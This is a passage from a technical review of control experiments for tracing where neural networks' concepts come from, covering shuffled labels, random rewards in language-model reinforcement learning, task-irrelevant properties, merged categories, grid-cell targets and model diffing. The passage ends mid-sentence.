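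They would then train a probe to recognise accidents in photographs and test it on drawings. A probe that had learned only crumpled metal and smoke should do poorly there. They would run the same test for a concept that label-free networks already learn well, such as faces. If a label-free network recognised drawn accidents about as well as the caption-trained one, captions would be unnecessary. If all three label-free methods failed on drawn accidents but succeeded on drawn faces, a general inability to connect photographs with drawings could not explain the failure. They would also repeat the training with two and four times as many pictures to see whether the label-free scores were still rising. If those scores had levelled off near m₀ while the caption-trained network did well, the captions would be the most likely source of the concept.

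## Does it appear when the labels or rewards are random?

Removing the labels also changes the training task, so a difference between a labelled and a label-free network may come from the new task. Shuffling the labels avoids this problem. The experimenter randomly reassigns the existing labels among the inputs, then trains the network as usual. The inputs, the number of examples per label, the loss and the optimiser stay the same, and only the link between each input and its label is lost. The resulting score is m(X, Y′), the second term in the supervision effect.

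A network can fit shuffled labels only by memorising them. It may have to give one zebra the same label as a teapot and another zebra the same label as a violin. It can do this only if each picture keeps its random label throughout training. If the program drew a new label every time a picture appeared, the network could learn only how common each label is.

Altering the images during training gives the network some information even when the labels are random. A network that sees many crops of one image, always with the same random label, learns to treat the crops alike, much as it would in contrastive learning. For this reason, *What Do Neural Networks Learn When Trained With Random Labels?* (Maennel, Alabdulmohsin and colleagues, 2020) used no such alterations.

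### What random labels do to the first layer

Each unit in a network's first layer computes the dot product of its weight vector w and an input patch x. The covariance matrix Σx describes how the numbers in x vary together. Its eigenvectors, or principal axes, are directions along which the inputs vary independently, and its eigenvalues are the variances along those directions. Σw is the covariance matrix of the trained weight vectors, computed across units and many training runs.

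Maennel and colleagues prove that after training on random labels, the average weight vector is zero and Σw is *aligned* with Σx. If the inputs have a different variance along each axis, this means that the two matrices have the same principal axes. The proof assumes that the inputs follow a normal distribution with mean zero, and that the initial weights come from an isotropic distribution, one with no preferred direction. For convolutional layers, it also assumes that patches are independent and don't overlap. The argument uses symmetry:

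1. Choose a rotation or reflection G that leaves the distribution of inputs unchanged. Reversing the inputs along one principal axis is always an example.
2. Apply G to every input and every initial first-layer weight vector. The new starting point is exactly as likely as the old one, because the initial weights have no preferred direction and the labels have nothing to do with the inputs.
3. The first layer passes on only dot products, and (Gw)·(Gx) = w·x. The later layers therefore receive the same numbers as before, and the loss is the same.
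4. Each training step changes the first-layer weights by the same amount as before, but turned by G. Where the old run ended with w, the new one ends with Gw.
5. The trained weights w and Gw are therefore equally likely, so applying G can't change Σw. But reversing one axis changes the sign of the covariance between that axis and every other. Those covariances must be zero, which makes the data's principal axes the principal axes of the weights too.

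The second step fails when the labels are true, because reversing the inputs along an axis could turn pictures labelled "zebra" into pictures that look nothing like zebras. Such a training set would be much less likely than the original.

Suppose each input consists of two neighbouring pixels, both with variance 1 and with a correlation of 0.9. One principal axis is (1, 1), along which both pixels get brighter together, with variance 1.9. The other is (1, −1), along which one gets brighter and the other darker, with variance 0.1. Swapping the pixels leaves the distribution unchanged, so trained weights (a, b) are as likely as (b, a). The two weights must have the same variance s, and if their covariance is c,

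Σw = [ s c ; c s ]

Every matrix of this form has the axes (1, 1) and (1, −1), with variances s + c and s − c. Training on random labels can change s and c, but not the directions of the axes.

Before training, c is zero and the weights vary equally in every direction. This already counts as aligned, so the evidence of learning is in the variances, not in alignment alone. If training led to s = 1 and c = 0.6, the weights would vary four times as much along the shared-brightness axis as along the contrast axis (1.6 against 0.4). The proposition doesn't predict these values. In experiments, the weights usually varied more along directions where the data varied more, up to a point, after which the relation reversed. Maennel and colleagues suggest, but don't prove, that training moves faster along the more variable directions but limits the strongest ones, which would otherwise dominate the rest.

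The axes are also hard to measure when the variances are close. The same paper gives the standard error of an axis's angle as about √(λ₁λ₂/n) / |λ₁ − λ₂| radians, where λ₁ and λ₂ are the two variances and n is the number of weight vectors. With 100 vectors, the standard error is about 4 degrees for variances of 1.6 and 0.4, but about 57 degrees for variances of 1.05 and 0.95, which makes the measured axis almost uninformative.

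In practice the alignment is only approximate, because photographs don't follow a normal distribution and the patches in most networks overlap. Still, in a small network trained on CIFAR-10, the filters stayed much better aligned with the data's axes than with randomly chosen ones. This held for both random and real labels, probably because a patch of nine pixels reveals almost nothing about the label. The result fits Asano and colleagues' finding that one unlabelled picture is enough to train a good first layer. But covariance describes only pairs of pixels, and a concept such as "striped" depends on larger patterns, so the proposition doesn't predict whether it would survive random labels.

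### Moving on to a real task

Maennel and colleagues also tested whether training on random labels helps a network learn from true labels later. They trained networks on randomly labelled pictures and then on different pictures with their true labels. The first stage tends to enlarge the weights, which alone can speed up the second. To remove this effect, they scaled each layer's weights back to their original overall size, except in ResNet-18, where they saw no obvious way to do so without changing the network's predictions.

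The benefit remained after rescaling. In a network with one convolutional layer, drawing new filters at random from a normal distribution with the learned covariance reproduced the benefit. The individual filters evidently didn't matter as long as they varied in the right directions.

For a network with three convolutional layers, they computed filters from the pictures alone, without labels or training. They found the 16 directions in which a layer's inputs varied most, used these as its filters, and repeated the process for the next layer. They then trained the network on real CIFAR-10 labels:

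| Initial weights in the three layers | Test accuracy, 100 steps | Test accuracy, 1,000 steps | Training accuracy, 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 31% | 53% | 58% |
| From training on random labels | 39% | 57% | 78% |
| The data's 16 most variable directions | 40% | 56% | 68% |
| The data's 16 least variable directions | 15% | 44% | 47% |

On new pictures, the computed filters did as well as those learned from random labels, which suggests that the useful part of random-label training comes from the data's statistics. Training on random labels gave much higher accuracy on the training pictures, so the network also learned something else, but this helped little on new pictures.

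Training on random labels can also slow later learning. In one experiment, a VGG16 network first trained on five random classes learned faster than one that started from scratch, but with 50 random classes and slightly different settings, it learned more slowly. During the random-label training, units in the slower network's later layers came to respond to fewer and fewer pictures. Pictures with the same random label have nothing else in common, so a late unit is probably most useful when it responds to only a few particular pictures. These units output zero whenever their total input is negative. When the training pictures changed, many of the late units stopped responding. A unit that outputs zero for every picture receives no gradient, so it can't recover through changes to its own weights. Making the network wider reduced the problem.

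The results on ImageNet were mixed. In one set of experiments, random labels helped only ResNet-18, which was also the only model whose weights Maennel and colleagues had not rescaled.

An experimenter who probes only the last layers of a shuffled-label network may therefore miss a concept that the earlier layers still represent.

### Seeing a triangle in three corners

People tend to see a whole triangle even when the middle of each side is missing. Gestalt psychologists called this tendency *closure* and regarded it as innate. In *Neural Networks Trained on Natural Scenes Exhibit Gestalt Closure*, Kim, Reif and colleagues (2019) asked whether a network could learn it from photographs.

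They compared a network's activity for a complete triangle (c), three corners in their proper positions (a), and three corners turned the wrong way (d):

closure = s(f(a), f(c)) − s(f(d), f(c))

Here f gives the activity in the layer before the output, and s is cosine similarity. The score is positive if the network represents the aligned corners as more similar to the complete triangle than the disordered corners are. The researchers always showed the complete triangle at a different angle from the corners so that pixel overlap alone would not produce a positive score. They also varied how much of each side was visible.

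Inception, an image network trained on ImageNet labels, showed closure, and the effect grew as more of the sides became visible. When the network was trained on shuffled labels, the effect was weaker and grew less (F(5,1188) = 143.0, p < 0.0001), but averaged over all side lengths, it was still above zero (t(599) = 18.5, p < 0.0001). Kim and colleagues attribute the part that shuffling removed to the link between images and labels, and the part that remained to structure in the images themselves.

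The second attribution is doubtful because the untrained network also showed closure (t(599) = 19.7). Dividing each network's t by √600 gives its average closure in units of its own standard deviation, about 0.76 for the shuffled-label network and 0.80 for the untrained one. The standard deviations may differ, so this doesn't show that the untrained network had more closure. But it gives no reason to think that training on shuffled labels added any, and the architecture could account for all the closure that remained.

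Another of their experiments gives better evidence that the images mattered. They trained the same architecture to sort 1.2 million pictures of white noise into random classes, and its closure score was zero. With noise, memorising random labels eliminated the closure that the architecture provides, but networks that memorised random labels for photographs still showed closure. The labels were uninformative in both cases, so the photographs must have preserved the effect or created it again. Kim and colleagues also describe altering their training photographs with flips, shifts and changes of colour. If they did this in the shuffled-label runs, learning to give altered versions of a photograph the same label may have contributed too.

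The part that shuffling removed is also hard to interpret. Random labels carry no information about categories, but as Kim and colleagues point out, training on them also pushes the network towards features that happen to occur in pictures with the same label. They considered training an autoencoder without labels but preferred shuffling because it let them keep the same architecture. Without the autoencoder for comparison, they couldn't tell how much of the loss came from missing information and how much from memorising.

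### Missing labels and misleading labels

Frankle, Schwab and Morcos (2020), in *The Early Phase of Neural Network Training*, ran both kinds of control and got opposite results. They studied *sub-networks*, made by repeatedly training a network, deleting the 20% of weights closest to zero, and resetting the rest to their values from an earlier step. In a ResNet-20 trained on CIFAR-10, a sub-network with about 17% of the weights could match the full network if they reset its weights to their values at step 500, but did worse if they reset them to their initial values. Something useful therefore happens in the first 500 steps, or 1.25 epochs (passes through the training data).

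To test whether this depends on labels, they replaced the early steps with other kinds of training. Training with random labels for up to 10 epochs gave no improvement, and training longer lowered accuracy. Rotation prediction, RotNet's label-free task, did work, but it took 40 epochs, 32 times as long as the steps it replaced. Training for 40 epochs on blurred pictures with correct labels also worked.

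Frankle and colleagues used rotation prediction to show that the early phase doesn't require labels, although labels speed it up considerably. The random-label result alone might have led them to conclude that labels were required. They measured how well sub-networks train, so their results don't show which concepts either kind of training produced.

The same problem affects experiments on concepts. If a concept scores well above the untrained baseline after training on shuffled labels, then it didn't need informative labels. If it scores no higher than the baseline, the network may have needed information from the true labels to learn the concept, or memorising the shuffled labels may have kept the network from representing it. Training a third network on the same pictures, with a task that doesn't need the labels, helps to separate these explanations. Rotation prediction is convenient because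 it is also a classification task, so the experimenter can keep the same loss and change only the output layer.

If the rotation network represents the concept and the shuffled-label network doesn't, learning the concept didn't require the labels, and memorising is the likely reason for the shuffled-label network's low score. If neither network represents it, missing information becomes a better explanation, though rotation may have been the wrong task for that concept. Measuring the concept throughout training would also help, because a score that rises and then falls as the network fits its random labels would point to memorising.

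### Random rewards

Reinforcement learning has a similar control, in which the reward ignores what the model wrote. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, a language model writes several answers to a question and a program gives each a reward of 1 if it is correct and 0 if it is not. A common training method, GRPO, then computes the *advantage* of each answer,

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean of r) / (standard deviation of r)

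and makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely.

In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a model specialised for mathematics, with several other rewards in place of the correct ones. They tested it on MATH-500, a set of 500 problems, on which it had scored 49.4% before this training.

| Reward given for | Gain on MATH-500 (points) |
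|---|---|
| The correct answer | 29.1 |
| The model's most common answer before training | 27.1 |
| A wrong answer that the model often gave | 24.1 |
| A coin flip | 21.4 |
| Any answer in the required format | 13.8 |

The coin-flip result is surprising because the reward contains no information about which answers are right. According to *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a review of 58 studies, random errors in the reward multiply the learning signal by J = 1 − ρ⁺ − ρ⁻, where ρ⁺ is the chance that a wrong answer is rewarded and ρ⁻ is the chance that a correct one isn't. For a coin flip, both chances are 0.5, so J is zero and the model should learn nothing.

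The gains depended strongly on the model family. General-purpose Qwen2.5 models improved clearly with every reward except the random one. OLMo2 models improved substantially only with correct rewards or, in some cases, majority votes, and Llama models gained little from spurious rewards or got worse. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) repeated part of the experiment in *Reasoning or Memorization?* and found the same contrast between Qwen2.5-Math-7B and a Llama model.

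Shao and colleagues attribute the effect to what the models had learned in pretraining. Before reinforcement learning, Qwen2.5-Math-7B wrote Python code in 65% of its answers, although it had no way to run the code. Answers with code were correct 60.9% of the time, compared with 28.0% for answers without it. Training with random rewards raised the share of answers with code to as much as 95.6%. Making the model begin with "Let's solve this using Python" raised its accuracy by 15 percentage points without any training, but doing the same with the Llama and OLMo2 models lowered theirs.

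With correct rewards, the use of code first rose and then fell as the model got better at solving problems in ordinary language. Similar gains in accuracy can therefore come from different changes in the model. Code use also explains only part of the gains. When Shao and colleagues did not reward answers containing Python, the gain from the format reward disappeared, but the MATH-500 gain from rewarding wrong answers remained.

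### Why a coin flip might help

Gupta and Joshi describe three competing explanations, and the question is still open. One is a bias in GRPO. The method uses the ratio of each token's new probability to its old one, and *clipping* stops an update from pushing this ratio further outside the range from 1 − ε to 1 + ε. With random rewards, upward and downward pushes cancel on average within the range, but outside it only pushes back toward the range remain.

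Clipping treats likely and unlikely tokens differently. If ε is 0.2, the upper limit for a token with an old probability of 0.9 is 1.08, which no probability can reach, so clipping can only push that token's probability up. For a token with an old probability of 0.02, the upper limit is 0.024. On balance, clipping favours what the model was already likely to write, which in Qwen2.5-Math-7B was often code.

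When Shao and colleagues turned clipping off, random rewards no longer gave a reliable improvement, though some runs improved by chance. In their February 2026 revision, they give clipping as the main explanation and say that gains from random rewards on Qwen models "do not reflect genuine capability improvements". *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) argues that clipping under random rewards mainly changes the model's entropy, a measure of how varied its outputs are, and doesn't supply an informative signal.

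Another explanation for gains from random rewards is that the model had already seen the test problems. When Wu and colleagues gave Qwen2.5-Math-7B the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem, it completed the problem word for word in 54.6% of cases, compared with 3.8% for Llama3.1-8B. It also answered 53.6% of these unfinished problems correctly. On a newer set of problems, it completed none exactly and answered 2% correctly. The researchers then trained it with either correct or random rewards on randomly generated arithmetic problems, which it could not have seen. Only the correct rewards gave steady gains.

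This is strong evidence that the MATH-500 results are unreliable as a measure of reasoning, but weaker evidence that the model was only recalling answers. Long arithmetic expressions differ from competition problems in more than novelty, and may give a model less opportunity to improve by switching methods. Shao and colleagues also report that Qwen2.5-Math-7B could still solve familiar problems when they changed the numbers, which suggests that it had memorised methods as well as answers. On AIME 2025, which was held after the models' training data ended, rewards other than the correct one changed scores by −0.4 to 4.5 points, but the test has only 30 questions, so each is worth 3.3 points.

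The third explanation is that strong models can improve under random rewards even without contamination. Gupta and Joshi cite work that found gains in models outside the Qwen family and concluded that the clipping bias was too small to carry a signal. Evidence from other families is limited, since of the 46 studies in their review that trained a model, 44 used Qwen.

A low starting score can also make the gain from training look larger. Wu and colleagues found that Qwen's base models did much worse when the prompt used the official chat format, and that much of Qwen2.5-Math-7B's apparent gain from reinforcement learning only restored the accuracy it had without that format. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu argue that training should at least beat showing the model a few worked examples in the prompt, which requires no training.

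### Changed answers and changed concepts

Accuracy and the use of Python are properties of a model's answers. If random rewards change them, correct rewards weren't necessary for that change. This doesn't show whether any concept became easier to read from the model's activity. The concept could have stayed the same while the model began to use it more, as in Laubrock's experiments on true and false statements.

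Unlike shuffled labels, random rewards also change the training data, because the model trains on answers it writes itself. AlphaZero has the same problem, and the same remedy would work here, which is to train two new copies of the model on saved answers from one run, one with the true rewards and one with the rewards shuffled among the answers to each question. Probing both copies and the original model would show whether the information in the rewards had affected the concept.

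*Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) looks inside models trained with spurious rewards and identifies layers that it associates with a switch from reasoning to recalling memorised answers. But it chose its test questions by treating those that the model got wrong before training and right afterwards as leaked. A model that had switched to a better method would also start to get such questions right, so this selection assumes part of what the experiment was meant to establish.

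## Does it depend on what the labels contain?

Random labels force a network to memorise, which can damage a concept that ordinary training would have left intact. A less disruptive control keeps the labels true and learnable but makes the concept useless for predicting them. If a probe reads the concept just as well after this training, the network didn't learn the concept for its usefulness in the task. Another control keeps the correct answers and changes only the format in which the network must give them.

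### Inference pairs in a single tense

Ravichander and colleagues made tense useless for natural language inference. They started from MultiNLI, a collection of 392,702 labelled training pairs:

1. A parser identified the tense of the main verb in both sentences of each pair.
2. They kept only pairs in which both main verbs were in the past tense, which left 69,652. Tense was now the same in every example, so it couldn't help to predict the labels.
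3. For comparison, they drew the same number of pairs from the whole collection, where tense varied.
4. They trained the same kind of network on each set, froze it, and trained a probe with one hidden layer to tell past from present in other sentences.

They did the same for grammatical number, using 102,452 pairs with singular subjects and 43,178 with singular objects. The simplest network, CBOW, adds up the vectors of the words in a sentence. The others are BiLSTMs, which read a sentence word by word in both directions and then average their states, take the maximum, or keep the last one. The table gives the probe's accuracy after training on varied sentences, followed by its accuracy after training on restricted ones:

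| Network | Tense | Subject number | Object number |
|---|---|---|---|
| CBOW | 82.36% / 82.20% | 76.55% / 75.69% | 75.49% / 74.38% |
| BiLSTM, average | 82.93% / 82.79% | 79.53% / 78.81% | 76.11% / 75.48% |
| BiLSTM, maximum | 81.14% / 81.04% | 78.56% / 79.51% | 74.79% / 72.44% |
| BiLSTM, last | 80.43% / 78.44% | 81.52% / 78.90% | 72.65% / 72.82% |

Guessing would give 50%. Training on varied sentences scored higher in 10 of 12 comparisons, but the average advantage was only 0.8 points, so usefulness for the task added little, if anything. The probe could not have succeeded by memorising a list of past-tense verbs, because its training and test sentences had different main verbs.

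The control changes the inputs as well as the labels, since the restricted networks were trained on few main verbs in the present tense. If the probe's accuracy had dropped, either change could have been responsible. Because it barely changed, the networks apparently didn't need useful labels or much variation in tense. Some variation probably remained, though, because the parser's method matched the probing dataset's tense labels for only 89% of sentences, and verbs in subordinate clauses weren't restricted.

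A network also gains nothing by discarding tense when tense is held constant. In Hermann and Lampinen's image experiments, training made irrelevant properties harder to read, but those properties varied from picture to picture, so a network could generalise better by ignoring them. An unneeded concept may therefore survive training if ignoring it wouldn't help the network generalise.

Hermann and Lampinen also tested a property that matched the label only some of the time, alongside one that predicted it perfectly. The first property's readability stayed roughly constant until the match became quite close, which suggests that a weak leftover correlation is acceptable in a control dataset. But usefulness doesn't always determine what a network represents. In their experiments on binary digits, an easy property sometimes suppressed a harder one that predicted the label more reliably.

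### Inherited word vectors

If these networks didn't learn about tense from the inference task, they may well have learned it from their word vectors. Every network in the table started with GloVe vectors, which had already been trained on text. Ravichander and colleagues therefore trained the networks on all of MultiNLI twice, once starting from GloVe and once from random vectors. With random vectors, the probe's accuracy on tense fell from 82.48% to 61.40% for the averaging BiLSTM, and from 83.74% to 60.14% for CBOW. For the averaging BiLSTM, the probe lost about two thirds of its margin over guessing. Its accuracy on subject number for the same network fell less, from 76.53% to 67.68%.

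Someone who probed only the finished network might have concluded that it learned tense from the inference labels, when it had mostly inherited that knowledge. But inheritance may not explain the whole drop. The BiLSTM with random vectors was also less accurate at inference (63.33% against 70.05%), so it may have learned less about language in general.

Making tense useless for the inference task still had little effect when the networks started from random vectors. The averaging BiLSTM scored 63.07% on tense after training on past-tense pairs and 63.75% after training on pairs with varied tenses. The part of these scores above 50% could come from the sentences in the inference task, the random weights or the probe. Testing an untrained encoder would show how much the weights and the probe contribute.

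These experiments date from 2020 and used networks that transformers have since largely replaced. Ravichander and colleagues left transformers to future work, and there seems to be no well-known replication. Inheritance would be a bigger problem in a replication with transformers, because researchers usually start from a model whose layers have all been pretrained on text. They could train one from scratch on the inference pairs, but 69,652 pairs are very few for learning a language.

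### A letter that doesn't matter

Ravichander and colleagues also built an artificial inference task to control how an irrelevant property related to the labels. The premise and hypothesis were strings of up to 30 letters, and the hypothesis followed from the premise if both began with the same letter, "a" or "b". The probe had to detect whether a string contained a "c". In one dataset, they inserted "c" into a random half of the strings. In another, they inserted it into both strings whenever the hypothesis followed, so its presence revealed the label. Two other datasets fell between these extremes.

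The probe detected "c" well above chance in all four cases, even when the letter was pure noise. Shrinking the network made "c" harder to detect but left accuracy on the inference task about the same. A larger probe didn't reliably do better. Networks may therefore keep irrelevant information when they have spare capacity. Ravichander and colleagues call this incidental encoding. It doesn't have to involve learning, though, because a recurrent network with random weights can also retain traces of the letters in its input.

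### Merging the categories

Labels can also make a concept useful without naming it, as scene labels did for lamps. In *Are Neurons Actually Collapsed?*, Yang, Steinhardt and Hu (2023) trained networks on CIFAR-10 photographs after merging the ten categories into five pairs. Airplanes shared a label with dogs, for example, and cats with ships. They then tested whether the networks still distinguished the members of each pair.

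There was a reason to expect that it wouldn't. When training continues after a network has fitted all its labels, the last-layer activity for training pictures with the same label tends to converge on a single point. If this *neural collapse* were complete, airplanes and dogs would become indistinguishable in that layer. Yang and colleagues found that the activity did form five tight clusters, but each cluster had two parts. They tested whether these parts matched the original categories:

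1. They trained a standard image network, ResNet-18, on the five merged labels.
2. Within each merged class, they reduced the last-layer activity to two dimensions with t-SNE, a method that tries to keep similar points close together, and divided the points into two clusters.
3. They used the resulting ten clusters as labels for a linear classifier on the original activity.
4. They matched the clusters to the ten real categories in whichever way gave the best accuracy on test pictures.

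The classifier reached over 93% accuracy, close to that of a network trained on all ten labels. The last step uses the true categories only to choose between two ways of matching each of the five pairs. Choosing the best of the 2⁵ = 32 combinations conveys just 5 bits, far too little to teach a network to tell airplanes from dogs.

The ten original categories appeared in the model's activity before the five merged ones, and were still distinct after 1,000 epochs of training. Yang and colleagues also tried the reverse, splitting each category at random to make 20 labels. The activity again formed ten groups early in training, and traces of them remained at the end.

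The distinction between airplanes and dogs must have come from the photographs, since the labels never separated them. But the labels still helped to identify both. Picking out one of ten equally common categories takes log₂ 10, or about 3.3 bits, and the merged "airplane or dog" label supplies 2.3 of them. The merged label also gave the network a use for both concepts, because airplanes and dogs look so different that a network can hardly recognise "airplane or dog" without detecting each separately.

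An experiment with CIFAR-100 fits this explanation. When Yang and colleagues trained a network on the dataset's 20 official groups of similar categories, it separated bicycles from buses but confused bicycles with motorcycles and crabs with lobsters. When they grouped categories at random, the network separated the categories within each group much better. Yang and colleagues attribute the difference to similarity in meaning. Similar animals are harder for any network to separate, but a network that has to give crabs and lobsters the same label can also use one detector for both. Training a self-supervised network on the same photographs would help to distinguish these explanations. If it separated crabs from lobsters, that would show the photographs contain enough information to tell them apart, and the shared label would be the more likely reason for the confusion.

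The finer categories also depended on the architecture, appearing in ResNet and DenseNet networks but not in VGG. Their clarity depended on the learning rate and the penalty on large weights. Yang and colleagues prove that a network with one hidden layer can preserve such categories when its inputs form four well-separated clusters that share two labels. Under certain conditions on the noise, the starting weights and the amount of data, inputs from the same cluster end up much closer together in the hidden layer than inputs from different clusters with the same label.

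### Grid cells and four ways to report a position

In navigation tasks, an experimenter can change the format of the answer while keeping nearly all of its information. A dispute about *grid cells* centers on this choice of format. Grid cells are neurons in the brain's entorhinal cortex that fire whenever an animal is at one of many positions arranged in a hexagonal lattice. They form groups called modules, and the lattices of cells in a module have the same spacing and orientation but are shifted relative to each other. *Place cells*, in the hippocampus, fire at one or a few places that form no regular pattern.

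Grid cells seem to help with *path integration*, which means keeping track of position by adding up one's own movements:

position(t + Δt) = position(t) + velocity(t) × Δt

An animal that walks 3 metres east and 4 metres north can in this way work out that it is 5 metres from where it started, without any landmarks. To train a network on the task, researchers give it a starting position and a series of velocities in a simulated room, and it has to report the position at each step. They have used several formats for the correct answer:

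- **Cartesian:** two coordinates, x and y.
- **Polar:** a distance and an angle.
- **Gaussian:** one number for each of many output units. A unit with preferred location c has the target exp(−‖x − c‖²/2σ²), which is highest when the animal is at c and falls off smoothly around it.
- **Difference of softmaxes:** a narrow bump minus a wider one with the same centre. Before the subtraction, each set of bumps is scaled to add up to 1 across the output units. The result is positive near the preferred location and negative in a ring around it.

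Several groups had reported that networks trained on path integration develop grid cells. Schaeffer, Khona and Fiete (2022), in *No Free Lunch from Deep Learning in Neuroscience*, tested this by training more than 11,000 networks with different architectures, optimisers and target formats. Most could locate the animal to within 10 cm, but few had even one unit with a grid score (a measure of sixfold symmetry in the unit's firing map) above 0.8. Networks trained on Cartesian, polar or Gaussian targets did not develop grid cells, but some trained on difference-of-softmaxes targets did.

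How often grid cells appeared depended on which settings the researchers included, so "few" is not an estimate of how often they would arise in general. The researchers concentrated on settings that had produced grids before, which should have made grids more common. The comparison between target formats is more informative.

### Why a ring of inhibition makes a lattice

Sorscher, Mel and colleagues (2023), in *A unified theory for the computational and mechanistic origins of grid cells*, explain why this format works. They consider a single hidden unit with firing map g, which has to help reproduce the target maps P:

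minimise ‖P − ggᵀP‖² + penalty(g), with gᵀg = 1

The penalty discourages negative firing. The first term depends on P only through PPᵀ, the matrix of similarities between the targets at each pair of positions. Away from the walls, the best maps for this term are combinations of the waves that are strongest in the targets.

For the difference of softmaxes, the strength of a wave with spatial frequency k is approximately

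strength(k) = exp(−σ₁²k²/2) − exp(−σ₂²k²/2)

where σ₁ and σ₂ are the widths of the narrow and wide bumps. Both terms equal 1 when k is zero, so the slowest variation cancels. If the widths are 12 and 24 cm, the strongest waves are about 78 cm long, and nearly three of them fit across a room of 2.2 metres. A single Gaussian bump has only the first term, which is largest at k = 0, so it favours no repeating pattern. Subtracting two bumps of equal height doesn't work either, because the wider bump has a larger total and slow variation dominates. Schaeffer and colleagues found that the earlier papers described targets of this equal-height kind, while their code used softmaxes. When they trained networks on the targets as described, no grids appeared.

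Waves of the right length can combine into many patterns, and the penalty on negative firing helps determine which one forms. Two equally strong waves at right angles add up to a square grid whose lowest points are 2 standard deviations below its mean. Three waves at 60 degrees to each other can add up to a hexagonal grid whose lowest points are only 1.22 standard deviations below its mean, so it has less negative firing to penalise.

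### The argument over what path integration contributes

The first highlight of Sorscher and colleagues' paper reads "RNNs trained to path integrate with nonnegative firing develop hexagonal grid cells", without mentioning the target. But the paper names the ring of inhibition as a condition. Broad targets without the ring gave square grids in all three architectures they tested, targets with it gave irregular patterns, and adding non-negative firing gave hexagons. One of these architectures didn't perform path integration. If the theory states when grids should appear, it predicts failures under other conditions.

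Sorscher and colleagues also found properties that the target doesn't obviously dictate. With a small penalty on large weights, their networks could track position beyond the walls of the training room. The networks' activity lay close to a torus, a doughnut-shaped surface also found in recordings of real grid cells. Removing the most grid-like units impaired the networks' estimates of position much more than removing the least grid-like ones. According to Schaeffer and colleagues, the group responded to the criticism by arguing that the theory already contained the critics' findings and that grids were robust to changes in the width of the target bumps.

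Schaeffer, Khona and colleagues (2023), in *Disentangling Fact from Grid Cell Fiction in Trained Deep Path Integrators*, answer that their objection was never about fine-tuning. They object to choosing a target because it produces grids and then presenting the grids as a result of path integration. The difference of softmaxes doesn't make networks better at path integration, and it produces grid-like units even in networks that receive no velocities. They also ran new tests:

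- They varied the width of Gaussian targets from 5 to 50 cm and found no lattices clearer than those in filtered noise.
- Sorscher's group had released code that produced square lattices from Gaussian targets, but it used a different architecture that randomly switched off half the grid units during training. With little or none of this dropout, the lattices disappeared while path integration remained good.
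- Preventing negative firing raised scores for square symmetry even more than scores for hexagonal symmetry, which the theory doesn't predict.
- The reply had shown stable grids for target widths of 11 to 13 cm. Over a range of 8 to 20 cm, grids often disappeared.

Real place cells may not resemble the targets that produced grids. Schaeffer and colleagues gave the output units several preferred locations and different widths, as real place cells have, and the networks still solved the task but developed no grids. *Testing Assumptions Underlying a Unified Theory for the Origin of Grid Cells* compared two of the theory's assumptions about place cells with biological recordings and found that neither was likely to be true. These findings are a serious problem for the theory as an account of the brain, but they don't affect the explanation of how the artificial networks acquired their grids.

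Dorrell and Whittington (2026), in *If Grid Cells are the Answer, What is the Question?*, give path integration a larger role than the critics do. They don't think sensitivity to settings is a fatal objection, since the brain could use the settings that work. They take the unrealistic targets more seriously, but point out that hexagons are only part of what needs explaining. Without path integration, targets with a ring of inhibition produce grids in two orientations, 30 degrees apart. With path integration, the grids line up, as they do in a real module. Alignment makes the next step easy to compute, because when all the cells in a module have the same lattice, the active cell and the animal's movement determine which cell should fire next, wherever the animal is.

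Dorrell and Whittington also optimised representations of position directly, without place-cell targets. They varied whether the representation had to support path integration and how the loss rewarded it for telling positions apart. A linear loss goes on rewarding greater separation between positions that are already easy to distinguish, whereas their nonlinear loss stops. When there were fewer neurons than positions, the best representations were:

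| Loss | Without path integration | With path integration |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | Place cells with one field | One module of grid cells |
| Nonlinear | Place cells with several irregular fields | Several modules of grid cells |

With more neurons than positions, ordinary place cells were best in every case. Path integration was therefore necessary but not sufficient for grid cells in this comparison. The nonlinear loss comes from Dorrell's earlier work, so the review is not neutral. According to the review, no model yet reproduces all the main properties of grid cells.

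One of the review's findings conflicts with Sorscher and colleagues' removal experiment. The review cites two papers in which trained networks could do path integration without grid units, using units that respond in parallel bands. Sorscher and colleagues measured position at the output, so removing grid units may have damaged the position output more than the path integration.

### Separating the task from its target

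The word "task" can conceal two sources of a concept. Path integration requires a network to know where it is, while the target determines the format in which it must report this. In the notation for supervision effects, let p be the true positions and let E₁ and E₂ be two formats from which p can be recovered. Then

format effect = m(X, E₁(p)) − m(X, E₂(p))

Shuffled labels can't reveal this effect, because shuffling removes the information from the answers but keeps their format. The same problem can arise with image labels. Suppose one network is trained to name the animal in a photograph, and another is trained to list its properties, including "striped". If every animal has a unique list, the name and the list contain the same information. But only the list mentions stripes explicitly, so training on it may make stripes easier to read from the network.

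Researchers could settle a similar dispute about grid cells by fixing the range of settings in advance and training many copies of each network, with and without path integration, on several target formats. One format would apply a random rotation Q to the matrix of successful targets, P, so that each output became a mixture of the original ones. Because PQ(PQ)ᵀ = PPᵀ, Sorscher and colleagues' theory predicts the same grids under squared error, although the individual outputs would no longer look like place cells. Another format would keep every position recoverable but weaken the waves that favour a lattice. If hexagons followed those waves whether or not the network had to integrate its path, the target would be their source. The task would be responsible for their alignment if they aligned only in networks trained to integrate their paths. Aligned grids that appeared across many formats,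 including those without these waves, would be much better evidence that path integration produces them.

Researchers could also stop supplying place cells as targets, as Sorscher and colleagues suggest for future work. *A simple model of co-emergence of grid and place fields* (2026) describes a model in which both kinds of cell develop together. Connecting a network that develops grid cells to one that develops place cells was not enough, perhaps because the two need different internal dynamics.

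## Is it absent from the model before fine-tuning?

Retraining a network with different labels or targets is practical for small models, but rarely for large language models. But developers often release a language model both before and after fine-tuning, so researchers can compare the two versions, a method called *model diffing*. It can reveal features that only one version has or, as Barez and colleagues point out, differences in how the versions use features they share.

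If the base model really lacks a concept that the fine-tuned model has, fine-tuning must have introduced it, whether through the new text or the answers attached to it. If the base model already has the concept, fine-tuning didn't create it, although the base model may have learned from some supervision too. As with label-free training, it is harder to show that a concept is absent than that it is present.

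### How a crosscoder compares two models

Suppose a text x produces the activity h_base(x) in one layer of the base model and h_chat(x) in the same layer of its chat version. A crosscoder reads both and gives each latent j a single activation, fⱼ(x), which is zero or positive. It then reconstructs the two models' activity using a separate set of directions for each:

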